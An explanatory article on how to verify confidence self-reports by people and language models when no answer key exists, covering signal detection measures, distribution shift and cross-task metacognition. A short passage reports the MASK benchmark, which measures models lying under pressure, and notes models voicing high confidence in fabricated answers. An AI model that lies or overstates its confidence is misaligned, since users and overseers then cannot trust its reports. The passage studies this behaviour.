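# Verifying a system's self-reports about its own accuracy without ground truth

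## What does a self-report of accuracy claim, and how can the answer key be missing?

A self-report of accuracy is a statement by a person or a machine about how likely its own answers are to be right. A doctor makes one when she says a diagnosis has an 80% chance of being correct, and so does a witness who says he is fairly sure he recognizes a face. Large language models, the text-producing programs behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, give such reports when asked. People use these reports to decide whether to act on an answer or check it first. Researchers normally test the reports against ground truth, or an answer key, which is a record of the correct answers that does not depend on the system being tested. For many questions no such record exists, so verifying the self-report requires other evidence.

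A self-report of accuracy involves two judgements. The first-order judgement is the answer itself, such as that the line on the left is the longest of nine. The second-order judgement, or confidence report, is an estimate of how likely that answer is to be right. Psychologists treat confidence reports as a basic case of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking.

The way an experimenter asks affects what the report is about. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), the model picks one of four options. The experimenters then show it the question again, with its own answer, and ask it to rate the probability that this answer is correct on a ten-class scale from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked two leading models for their confidence before and after they solved a problem. The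 earlier figures matched correctness only weakly and the later ones generally did better, but the models still reported high confidence in fabricated answers afterwards.

A model's confidence can also be measured without asking the model to state it. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe implicit measures based on the probability a model assigns to its answer at the output layer. In the studies they review, these measures separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. However, an outside observer has to make these measurements, and a user normally has only the system's statement.

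### One answer, or ability in general

Confidence in a single answer is local, while a belief about how well one does at a whole task or subject is global. Katyal and Fleming (2024), in *The future of metacognition research*, give the example of a student whose confidence in one test answer contributes to her estimate of how she did on the whole exam, which in turn shapes her view of her academic aptitude.

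Global reports are easy to collect but hard to interpret. For example, one memory questionnaire asks people how their memory compares with a year ago. A high rating may come from someone with a good memory and good insight, or from someone with a poor memory and too little insight to notice. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, make the general point that a single rating cannot distinguish a habit of rating oneself highly from a real lack of insight into one's own performance. Distinguishing them requires many answers, each with its own confidence report.

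People's beliefs about their overall performance also depend on whether they get feedback on their answers. Rouault, Dayan and Fleming (2019), in *Forming global estimates of self-performance from local confidence*, had 29 people judge which of two boxes held more dots. Each block alternated between two tasks, each of which was easy or difficult and came with or without feedback on each choice. At the end of the block, people picked the task they thought they had done better on, and a cash bonus depended on their score in that task. Feedback did not affect actual performance, which averaged 85% on easy tasks and 67% on difficult ones, yet people rated themselves lower without it. When an easy task without feedback was paired with a difficult task with feedback, they picked the difficult one more often, although they had done worse at it.

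### A hundred answers with a key

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right at that confidence. It is a property of a run of reports. One wrong answer given at 90% refutes nothing, just as one dry day does not refute a forecaster who put the chance of rain at 60%. Suppose that a system answers 100 questions and uses only two levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong | Total |
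|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| 60% | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| All answers | 78 | 22 | 100 |

The system got 54 of the 60 answers it gave at 90% confidence right (90%) and 24 of the 40 it gave at 60% confidence right (60%), so its calibration is perfect. Its average confidence and its share of right answers are both 78%, so a global estimate of 78% would also have been correct.

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. "Type 2" means the task is to detect one's own correctness, rather than something in the outside world as in type 1. To draw the curve, the researcher uses each confidence level in turn as the cut-off between "high" and "low" and calculates two rates. The hit rate is the share of right answers that got high confidence, here 54 of 78,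 or 0.69. The false alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that got high confidence, here 6 of 22, or 0.27. The curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.27, 0.69) to (1, 1).

The area under it has a plainer meaning, which Steyvers and Peters also give: it is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer carries more confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. There are 78 × 22 = 1,716 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 54 × 16 = 864 of them the right answer has the higher confidence. In 54 × 6 + 24 × 16 = 708 the two are level. So

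area = (864 + ½ × 708) / 1,716 = 1,218 / 1,716 ≈ 0.71.

A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means perfect separation.

Perfect calibration doesn't require any sensitivity. If the same system had given 78% for every answer, its calibration would still be perfect, but the area would drop to 0.5. Fleming and Lau describe the opposite case, a person who gives 90% to each of her right answers and 80% to each of her wrong ones, while only 60% of her answers are right. Her area is 1, but her average confidence of 86% is far too high and would mislead anyone who took it at face value. Her Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is 0.262. Lower is better, and she would have scored slightly better, 0.24, by giving 60% every time.

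The area also tends to rise when the task gets easier, so psychologists often prefer a measure relative to task performance. This measure, called metacognitive efficiency or the M-ratio, is meta-d′ divided by d′.

### The same answers without the key

Without the table's two middle columns, we know only that 60 answers were given at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%. Anywhere from 0 to 60 of the first group could be right, and anywhere from 0 to 40 of the second. The two counts are consistent with all 61 × 41 = 2,501 combinations, and overall accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. The area is 1 if all the 90% answers are right and all the 60% answers are wrong, and 0 if the reverse is true.

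Collecting more answers does not narrow the range of possible accuracies, which is just as wide with 60,000 reports at 90% and 40,000 at 60%. Statisticians would say that accuracy is not identifiable from these data, meaning that more than one value fits them. Assuming that the system is well calibrated gives an accuracy of 78%, but calibration is the property being tested.

The structure of the questions can allow a partial check without an answer key. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), researchers collected models' confidence in each of the four options of a multiple-choice question. Since only one option can be right, the four figures should add up to 100%. They added up to roughly 198–315% when the researchers presented each option as the model's own answer, and roughly 135–243% when they presented it as the user's. From these totals we can tell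 that the figures are too high on average, but not which answers are right or how many of the model's actual choices were.

### Why a key may be missing

Sometimes a question has a correct answer, but nobody has it yet or can afford to get it. A forecast about 2040, for example, can't be checked until 2040. Rouault and colleagues note that the outcomes of everyday decisions can be ambiguous or late, or may never arrive. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) list cases that arise with language models, including outputs too long or complicated for a human to understand and behaviour too rare for anyone to observe reliably. In many of these cases, a tester could get the answers by paying or waiting, and could use the answers to a random sample of the questions to estimate accuracy on the rest.

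More effort does not help when several answers are defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that rate other models' outputs for qualities such as helpfulness or toxicity. Whether a remark is toxic can depend on the cultural context, and careful raters disagree. The usual practice merges the human ratings into one "gold label" per item and scores the model against it. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" reasonable still has to pick one, so the label does not record that both seemed reasonable. When Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as raters of toxicity, the model selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for more than one reasonable rating. A confidence report such as "90% sure that this is toxic" has no definite truth condition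 until somebody decides whether it is a claim about the remark or a prediction of what most raters would say.

When people report their preferences or feelings, they set the standard for what counts as correct. If someone chooses crisps over chocolate and is 80% sure of her choice, no outside record can show that the choice was wrong, though it may conflict with her other choices or with the prices she would pay for each snack. Experimenters sometimes use other people's ratings as the answer key. In *Measurement of metacognition of emotional dimensions*, participants sorted pictures into pleasant and unpleasant and rated their confidence from 1 to 100. The analysis counted a response as incorrect if it departed from the picture's normative rating. A participant who accurately reports disliking a picture that most people enjoy is therefore counted as wrong about her own feeling. This scoring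 makes it possible to compute the area under the type 2 curve, but the result partly measures how typical her feelings are.

A report can also be about an experience that only the reporter has. Fleming and Lau consider a person in a vision experiment who vividly hallucinates a target and reports it with high confidence. Her report is a confident error by the experimenter's key, but it may correctly describe what she saw, because the key covers only what was on the screen. The key was similarly limited in Lindsey's (2026) *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which tested Anthropic's Claude models. Lindsey planted the internal pattern for a known concept in a model's activity and asked whether the model noticed anything, so the key covered the concept's presence and identity. It did not cover Claude Opus 4.1's description of the planted thought as "overly intense", and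 Lindsey warns that this description may be embellishment. People disagree about whether outsiders can ever check such descriptions.

### Honesty, accuracy and grounding

Calling a self-report trustworthy can mean that it is honest, accurate or grounded. A report is honest if it states what the system believes. It is accurate if it is true, which for confidence reports means that they are calibrated over many answers. It is grounded if the state it describes causes the report.

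Honesty and accuracy can easily occur without each other. *Truthful AI* (2021) distinguishes an honest system, which states only what it believes, from a truthful one, which states only (or almost only) what is true. A sincere person with false beliefs is honest but says false things, while a liar with false beliefs may tell the truth by accident. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines the honest answer as the one most probable given the agent's own beliefs, which any agent can give however little it knows. The paper also warns that rewarding true answers in training will not necessarily produce honest ones.

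Unlike a test of accuracy, a test of honesty needs no answer key. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first put a model in a situation with an incentive to misstate a fact. They then asked it about the same fact several times in neutral terms and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. They counted a lie when the statement made under pressure contradicted that belief. Only their separate measure of accuracy used the true answers. Across 27 models of that period, more training compute went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty (−0.60). The method depends on finding a belief, and when the neutral answers conflicted, Ren and colleagues recorded "no belief". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the more general point that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what,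 if anything, a model assesses to be true.

The same split applies to confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for the match between how decisive a model's wording sounds to people and the model's internal confidence. The score for one response is 1 minus the average gap between the two across its assertions. If two assertions both sound 90% certain and the model's internal confidence is 90% for one and 50% for the other, the gaps are 0 and 0.4 and the score is 0.8. The calculation doesn't use the true answers, so a model can score 1 even when all its assertions are wrong.

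A self-report can be accurate without being grounded. A grounded report would change if the internal state it describes changed. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as "a transformer-based language model". The description is accurate, but the model gives it because of its training, without inspecting its own architecture. Atkinson and colleagues reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded.

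A confidence report can likewise be right for the wrong reason. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on every question about capital cities because that was its average accuracy in training. It is calibrated over those questions, but the figure stays the same even when the model has no information about a particular country. A tester with an answer key would discover this quickly once the questions turned to obscure capitals, but a tester without one would see the same 90% that a grounded report might have given. A report can also be grounded but inaccurate, like a thermometer that always reads two degrees high.

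Current models may contain more information about their own accuracy than they report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes poor verbal calibration to a failure to read out a signal already present inside the model. Estimating accuracy from that signal and steering the stated confidence to match it improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

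## How is confidence tested when the experimenter knows the answer?

The most developed tests of confidence come from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical stimuli to what people perceive. Rahnev, Balsdon and colleagues (2022) describe the usual trial in *Consensus Goals in the Field of Visual Metacognition*. A participant looks at a simple image, chooses between two descriptions of it, and then rates her confidence in the choice. The image might be a small patch of grey stripes that tilts left or right. The experimenter makes the image and therefore knows whether the participant chose correctly.

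Each trial takes seconds, so one person can do thousands. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which 75 people each judged 3,350 times whether a 7 × 7 grid held more X's or more O's, and rated their confidence each time on a four-point scale. Experimenters make such tasks hard because they need enough wrong answers to test whether confidence distinguishes them from right ones.

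### From hits and false alarms to the M-ratio

Suppose that a participant sees 100 long lines and 100 short ones and has to tell which is which. She answers "long" to 84 of the long lines, so her hit rate is 0.84. She also answers "long" to 16 of the short lines, so her false-alarm rate is 0.16. The standard measure of her performance is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the centre. Here z(0.84) is 0.99 and z(0.16) is −0.99, so d′ is about 2.0.

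This formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that each line produces a noisy internal impression of its length. The impressions from long and short lines form two overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The participant answers "long" whenever the impression exceeds a cut-off. If she preferred to answer "long" and lowered her cut-off, her hit rate might rise to 0.93 and her false-alarm rate to 0.31. Her share of right answers would fall from 84% to 81%, but d′ would still be about 2.0, because it measures how well she can tell the lines apart, whichever answer she prefers.

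The same theory predicts how informative her confidence could be. In this theory, an ideal observer bases both the choice and the confidence rating on the same impression, and is more confident the further that impression lies from the cut-off. Fleming and Lau explain that performance limits metacognitive sensitivity in this model. Someone who guesses every answer cannot tell her lucky guesses from her unlucky ones. For each value of d′ and each cut-off, the theory yields exactly one type 2 ROC curve, and the curves for different values of d′ do not overlap. A researcher can therefore find the ideal observer who would have produced the participant's confidence ratings, and that observer's d′ is the participant's meta-d′.

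Our participant got 168 of 200 answers right. Say she had high confidence in 100 of those 168 (60%) and in 10 of her 32 wrong answers (31%). An ideal observer with a d′ of 2.0 who was highly confident in 60% of the right answers would have been highly confident in only 14% of the wrong ones, or about 5 of the 32. The ideal observer who matches her 60% and 31% has a d′ of only 1.2, so her meta-d′ is 1.2. Then

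M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′ = 1.2 / 2.0 = 0.6.

Fleming and Lau would read this as 60% efficiency, with 40% of the evidence behind the choice lost by the time she rates her confidence. Rahnev warns against assuming such a loss, because a participant whose standard for "high confidence" drifts from trial to trial also gets a low M-ratio, and meta-d′ can't distinguish this drift from a loss of evidence. The ratio can also exceed 1, for example if she gets more information after choosing.

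Comparing people with an ideal observer can change what a result means. In *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, Peters and Lau (2015) showed nine people two brief displays per trial, only one of which contained a striped patch. The patch was hard to see because other images flashed before and after it. The participants judged the tilt in both displays and bet on the judgement they were more confident in. At a contrast where they judged the patch's tilt correctly 75% of the time, they bet on the display with the patch only about 69% of the time. A simulated ideal observer showed the same gap, because judging the tilt involves noise from one display while the bet involves noise from both. The gap is therefore not evidence that the participants saw more than they were aware of seeing.

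### What distorts the scores

Researchers adopted the M-ratio because they wanted a score that didn't depend on task difficulty or on how readily people gave high ratings. It only partly succeeds, since higher confidence ratings inflated the ratio in studies that Katyal and Fleming cite. A bolder participant can therefore appear to judge her own accuracy better than a cautious one. Bets like those in Peters and Lau's experiment largely avoid this problem because the participant compares two of her own judgements instead of using a rating scale.

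The ratio also becomes unstable when d′ is small. If the true numerator is 1.2 and the true d′ is 2.0, underestimating d′ by 0.2 changes the ratio from 0.6 to 0.67. If the true values are 0.24 and 0.4, the same error doubles the ratio from 0.6 to 1.2. Rahnev advises experimenters to aim for a d′ above 1, which corresponds to roughly 69% correct answers.

Many experiments use a staircase, which makes the task harder after right answers and easier after wrong ones to hold performance steady. Katyal and Fleming point out that this can inflate metacognitive efficiency, because the changing difficulty is a cue to confidence. Suppose a participant gets 95 of 100 easy trials right and 65 of 100 hard ones, and reports high confidence on every easy trial and low confidence on every hard one. Her confidence never varies within either set, so the area under the type 2 curve is 0.5 for each, meaning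 that her confidence gives no information about which answers were right. Over all 200 trials, the area is 0.73. It is higher only because she noticed which images were hard to see, as a bystander could have, but it could be mistaken for evidence that she knew which of her answers were wrong.

Another way to deal with differences in performance is to find two conditions in which people do equally well and compare their confidence. Maniscalco, Graham Castaneda and colleagues, in *The relative psychometric function*, argue that this is not enough. Failing to find a difference in performance does not prove that there is none, and the size and even the direction of a difference in confidence can depend on the level at which the experimenter matched performance. They propose comparing whole curves. The experimenter varies the strength of the stimulus, x, and fits one curve for performance, P₁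 = F₁(x), and another for confidence, P₂ = F₂(x). Working back from performance to stimulus strength gives confidence as a function of performance:

P₂ = F₂(F₁⁻¹(P₁)).

For example, if people get 75% right at a certain contrast and their average confidence at that contrast is 2.4 out of 4, the new curve passes through (75%, 2.4). In a test with moving dots, the curve changed with the density of the dots, so confidence could differ even when accuracy was the same. The method requires even more control than an ordinary confidence experiment, since the experimenter has to know the strength of each stimulus as well as the right answer.

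### Seventeen measures compared

Until recently, researchers mostly assumed that measures of metacognition had good statistical properties. Rahnev tested 17 of these measures on six datasets from the Confidence Database, a public collection of experiments with confidence ratings. All six datasets came from two-choice perceptual tasks.

He first checked whether the measures respond to a loss of insight. On a small share of trials, he made confidence less informative by lowering it one point for right answers and raising it one point for wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as they should. In the experiment with X's and O's, average meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2% of trials, and to 0.72 when he altered 6%.

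He then measured how much each score changed for irrelevant reasons. The table gives some of his results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Measure | Easier task | Higher average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the type 2 curve | 2.29 | 0.51 |
| meta-d′ | 2.47 | 0.44 |
| M-ratio (meta-d′ / d′) | −0.18 | 0.27 |
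| Difference (meta-d′ − d′) | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| Meta-noise | −0.29 | −0.21 |
| Meta-uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.27 |

Without a correction for performance, people look far more insightful on easier tasks. Dividing by d′ removes most of this effect, while subtracting d′ overcorrects. Fleming and Lau recommended the area under the curve because, in theory, average confidence doesn't affect it, but in these data it rose with average confidence more than the M-ratio did.

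The last two measures come from explicit models of how people form confidence. Meta-noise is the amount of noise that corrupts the rating but not the choice. Meta-uncertainty, from a model called CASANDRE, is a person's uncertainty about her own uncertainty. It depends least on task difficulty, but it was also the least precise of the 17 measures. Rahnev notes that noise alone can make a measure seem independent of other things.

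Rahnev computed each score separately from the odd and the even trials. With 100 trials at a time, the two halves agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.86, but with 50 trials the correlation was only 0.42. People's measured insight varied a lot from day to day. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the M-ratio's reliability across days was 0.23 with 100 trials and only 0.42 with 400. Average confidence was much more stable, with a reliability above 0.86.

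The day-to-day figures come from one experiment with 70 people, and Rahnev asks for replications before anyone draws strong conclusions. If the figures replicate, an M-ratio measured today is weak evidence of how well the same person will judge their own answers next week, even on the same task. The ratio is more useful for comparing conditions within a group, where differences between people matter less.

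Rahnev still recommends the M-ratio as the default, because no other measure was clearly better. He advises researchers to collect at least 100 trials per person, or 400 to study differences between people, and to keep difficulty constant. He also suggests checking results with meta-noise, because changes in average confidence bias it in the opposite direction.

### When confidence moves and perception doesn't

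Researchers also use confidence as evidence of what people experience. If a participant becomes surer that a line is long, perhaps it looks longer to her. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues tested this with 204 participants in two experiments (*Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, 2025). In each trial, participants saw a line for half a second. They then either judged, with high or low confidence, whether it was shorter or longer than a reference line, or used a mouse to draw a line of the same length. They didn't know which task would follow until the line had gone. The drawing served as an independent measure of how long the line had looked.

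The experimenters used a different method in each of three groups to push judgements towards "long" or "short". One group saw the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is. A second group saw three times as many long lines as short ones, or the reverse. A third group lost five points for mistakes in one direction and one point for mistakes in the other. All three methods shifted people's choices, but only the illusion changed the lines they drew (d = 1.17). The effects of frequency and penalties on the drawings were close to zero (0.02 and −0.09).

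Confidence shifted in all three groups, so it can change even when the line looks the same. The researchers found the line length at which each person was least confident and compared it between the "long" and "short" conditions. When people gave their choice and confidence together, the effect was 0.74 for the illusion, 0.45 for frequency and 0.61 for penalties. In the second experiment, when people rated their confidence after choosing, the effects were 0.81, 0.57 and 0.42, respectively.

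Confidence that reflects how likely an answer is to be right should shift with frequency. If long lines are three times as common, a participant has good reason to be surer of "long". In the group given penalties, however, incentives changed the confidence reports without giving participants any new evidence about the line's length. The evidence for this effect was weaker in the second experiment, where the data were only about four times as likely if the penalties had an effect as if they had none. The ratings were also coarse, since participants could choose only "high" or "low", and the experimenters reminded them to use both about equally often.

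The conclusion about experience depends on the drawings, and Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues accept that no one can be certain a measure captures only experience. They argue that biases in drawing are unlikely to have exactly cancelled out real changes in perception in two separate groups. In an exploratory analysis, the illusion shifted confidence more than choices, while frequency and penalties shifted choices more than confidence. Comparing the effects on confidence and choices may therefore help to distinguish a change in perception from a change in strategy.

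Computing the M-ratio did not remove the problem. In the first experiment, insight differed between the "long" and "short" conditions when one kind of line was more common (d = 0.99), although there was no reason for it to differ. The second experiment was inconclusive on this point.

The illusion also shows the limits of the answer key. A participant who answers "long" because the line looks long to her is marked wrong, like the person in the previous section who confidently reports a hallucinated target. The experimenter's choice of key determines whether the test measures how accurately participants judge the line's actual length or how accurately they report the way it looks to them.

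### What known-answer tasks leave out

Katyal and Fleming support these methods and helped develop them, but argue that the pursuit of rigour has narrowed the field. When the psychologist John Flavell described metacognition in 1979, he included people's lasting beliefs about their own minds as well as their passing feelings about a task. A test that only scores confidence in each answer misses those lasting beliefs, which may determine, for example, whether a student drops a subject.

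They worry that researchers who define an ability by a task or a score end up studying the task or score instead of the ability. Researchers build ever more detailed models of confidence but give little attention to other parts of metacognition. They may also apply meta-d′ to abilities it was not designed to measure, and theories built on a few laboratory tasks may fail outside them. The field has partly acknowledged the problem. One of the goals that 26 researchers agreed on in Rahnev and colleagues is to expand beyond two-choice tasks, which would allow more varied questions, though not necessarily ones without a known answer.

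Questionnaires are an older and much broader tool. They can cover a person's memory over a year, or her ability in general, without any laboratory task. They record reasonably well what people believe about themselves, but there is a problem with using them to measure how accurate those beliefs are. As with the memory questionnaire in the previous section, someone who doesn't notice her own lapses will report few of them. The questionnaire therefore works only if she already has the self-knowledge it is meant to measure. Adding more questions of the same kind doesn't help, because she answers them all with the same faulty insight.

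The usual remedy is to compare the self-rating with something external. *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026) describes the Patient Competency Rating Scale, which compares patients' ratings of their own abilities with clinicians' ratings. This avoids the circularity, but Katyal and Fleming object that the size of the discrepancy still doesn't separate generous ratings from poor insight. Suppose two patients score 3, 5 and 7 out of 10 on three tests. One rates herself 6, 8 and 10, and the other rates himself 8 each time. Both overrate themselves by three points on average, but the first can tell which tests went better and is just too generous, while the second shows no sign of being able to tell.

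It is also unclear how far the different tools measure the same thing. *Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving* (2023) notes that researchers have seldom compared questionnaires with confidence judgements or with recordings of people thinking aloud. A finding from one tool may therefore not hold for another, even when researchers use the same name for what both measure.

The Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of poor performers to overestimate themselves, is a good reason to keep the narrow methods. The popular explanation is that people who lack a skill also can't tell that they lack it. Katyal and Fleming describe a model that produces the effect without any such deficit. Suppose everyone has only noisy evidence about how they did and sensibly adjusts their estimate halfway towards a typical score of 60%. On average, someone who scored 40% will guess 50%, and someone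 who scored 80% will guess 70%. The weaker performer overestimates their score even though both reasoned in the same way. Overall self-ratings alone can't distinguish this explanation from the popular one. Studies that measured confidence answer by answer found that differences in metacognition can contribute to the effect but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

The case for widening the tests is that narrow ones can give a misleading picture of a person. In one study that Katyal and Fleming review, people with more compulsive symptoms were more confident in their individual answers but less confident in their overall performance. They would have seemed overconfident to a researcher who tested only individual answers and underconfident to one who used only a questionnaire.

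Katyal and Fleming want to combine the two approaches. To test beliefs about overall performance, researchers can have people do a task many times, ask how well they did, and compare their estimates with their actual scores. This extends the method to a broader kind of self-knowledge and avoids the circularity of questionnaires, but researchers still need to know the correct answers. Confidence in one's own feelings or preferences is harder to test this way, because the experimenter doesn't choose what a person feels the way she chooses the tilt of a patch.

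## Does good self-assessment on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones?

When some answers are missing, people usually test the system on similar questions with known answers and assume that the result holds for the rest. For example, a hospital might test a diagnostic model on past cases with confirmed diagnoses. If the diagnoses it gave at 90% confidence were right 90% of the time, staff will assume that 90% confidence on a new case also means a 90% chance of being right.

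Applying results from checkable questions to uncheckable ones assumes that confidence is related to correctness in the same way for both. That may be wrong. Questions often have known answers because they are easier or more common, or because somebody cared enough to settle them. A language model is also more likely to have seen questions with known answers in its training text.

### Two worlds with the same evidence

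We can't tell from the unchecked questions whether the assumption is true. Suppose the system from the first section, which was perfectly calibrated and got 78 of 100 checked questions right, now answers 100 questions like "Will doctors still consider this drug safe in 2050?" It again gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and 40 at 60%.

Two worlds, A and B, could be identical in everything anyone can observe today, including the drugs, the trial results and the texts the system learned from. In world A, the system's judgements about these drugs are as reliable as its earlier answers. In world B, many of the drugs that look safest do harm that takes decades to appear.

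| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the checked questions | 78 of 100 | 78 of 100 |
| Right at 90% confidence, drug questions | 54 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Right at 60% confidence, drug questions | 24 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Accuracy on the drug questions | 78% | 46% |
| Area under the type 2 curve, drug questions | 0.71 | 0.31 |

The system has the same information in both worlds, so it gives the same answers with the same confidence. In world B, its more confident answers are more often wrong, but a tester in 2026 can't tell which world she is in.

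Machine-learning researchers study this problem as distribution shift, in which the cases a model handles in use differ from those it was tested on. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg et al., 2022) presents a method for predicting a model's accuracy on new cases without knowing the right answers. The method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old answers above it equals the share that were right. If 80% of the old answers were right and 80% had confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 65% of the new answers are above 0.7, the predicted accuracy is 65%. The paper also proves a limit on all such methods. Without further assumptions, the available data determine a model's accuracy only if they also determine how the right answers depend on the cases, which is what the missing answers would have shown. Otherwise, the same data can be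 consistent with different accuracies, and a method will give the same estimate whichever one is true.

Methods of this kind must therefore assume something about what has changed. The common assumption, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is that the mix of cases may change but the relation between a case and its right answer does not. Suppose a model gets 95% of easy cases right and 65% of hard ones, and the old cases were half easy and half hard. If 80% of the new cases are hard, the tester reweights the old results and predicts an accuracy of 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 65% = 71%. This works if the new hard cases are like the old ones. It would not help in world B, where the relation has changed.

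Newer methods use different assumptions. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) describes the problem as ill-posed when there are no limits on how the new cases can differ from the old ones. Its method looks for the distribution closest to the old data that matches selected statistics of the new data, and its error-rate estimates were 30–70% better than those of earlier methods on several kinds of shift. Measuring that improvement required the right answers to the new cases, so the result shows that the assumptions were good enough for those datasets. A tester without the answers has to argue that her own case is similar.

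Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a related result for classifiers that express doubt by returning a set of possible labels, such as three diagnoses. For every disease, the set should include the right label at least a target share of the time, for example 90%. Han and colleagues construct two populations that match in all the old labelled data and all the new unlabelled cases. They differ only in one group of new cases, some of which have a certain disease in one population but not in the other. A rule that meets the target in both populations has to list the disease for enough of these cases that its sets are needlessly large in one of the populations. Collecting more unlabelled cases doesn't help, but a justified assumption about how the new cases relate to the old ones can.

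### Insight across tasks in people

Researchers can still test how well self-assessment carries over from one kind of question to another when both have known answers. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) gave 181 young adults four two-choice tasks with 40 trials each. The participants remembered word pairs, answered general-knowledge questions, judged which of two circles held more dots, and added up the numbers in strings such as 7A5N2. They rated their confidence after every answer.

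People with a high M-ratio on one task tended to have a high one on the others. The correlations ranged from 0.28 (word pairs and dots) to 0.69 (general knowledge and dots), so the variation that two tasks shared ranged from less than a tenth to almost half. These figures come from a statistical model that pools information across participants to make up for the small number of trials. When the researchers calculated each person's ratios separately, the correlations were only 0.05 to 0.25. Ratios based on 40 trials are very noisy, as Rahnev's results would suggest, and noise weakens correlations, so the model's higher figures may be closer to the truth. But they are also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.36 to 0.94 for the 0.69 correlation.

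Other studies also found a modest link. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* found a correlation of 0.31 between visual and memory tasks among 96 people. *Domain generality in metacognitive ability* (Lund, Correa and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study, tested vision, memory for recent events, and general knowledge of nutrition and of global economics. It found up to 15–20% shared variance, or a correlation of about 0.4. The lowest correlation was between the two knowledge tasks, although the researchers had matched them in format and difficulty. Choosing test questions that resemble the unchecked ones therefore doesn't guarantee that the result will carry over.

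Even a perfect correlation would only mean that people keep their rank from one task to the next, and their scores could still change a lot. In *Metacognitive Domains Are Not Aligned along a Dimension of Internal-External Information Source*, the same people had an average M-ratio of 1.38 on a memory task and 0.84 on a visual one. A tester relying on the memory result alone would have greatly overestimated people's insight into their own accuracy on the visual task.

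People's average confidence also carries over to some extent. It correlated at 0.19 to 0.39 between tasks in Mazancieux and colleagues' study. Corrections to people's beliefs about themselves seem to carry over less. In *Domain-specific updating of metacognitive self-beliefs*, Banellis, Allen and Hoogervorst asked 330 people about their abilities before and after tests of memory, vision and general knowledge. They thought less of their abilities afterwards, but adjusted their opinion of each ability according to how they had done on that test. Someone who has learned from checkable questions that she is overconfident may therefore remain overconfident about other subjects.

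All of these tasks had right answers, so the correlations don't show whether insight extends to questions of preference.

### The choice of test questions

The choice of questions can also make a test's result misleading. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that this explains much of the overconfidence in earlier experiments. In their theory, people answer a question like "Which of these two cities is larger?" by using a cue, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league, and their confidence reflects how often the cue works in general.

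Suppose the cue gives the right answer for 80 of 100 pairs of cities, and a participant who relies on it is 80% confident each time. If the tester asks about all 100 pairs or a random selection of them, the participant is well calibrated. But a quiz writer who likes surprising answers might keep all 20 pairs for which the cue fails and only 30 of the others. The participant now gets 30 of 50 right, or 60%, and looks overconfident by 20 points, although she reasoned the same way. Gigerenzer and colleagues found clear overconfidence on ordinary general-knowledge questions but almost none on randomly drawn pairs of German cities.

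Griffin and Tversky (1992), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, objected that selecting questions at random doesn't always remove overconfidence. When people compared randomly drawn US states, they were still overconfident about which had the higher voter turnout. The choice of questions can therefore create apparent overconfidence but does not explain all of it. Conversely, if the checked questions are unusually straightforward, the system will look better calibrated than it is on the rest.

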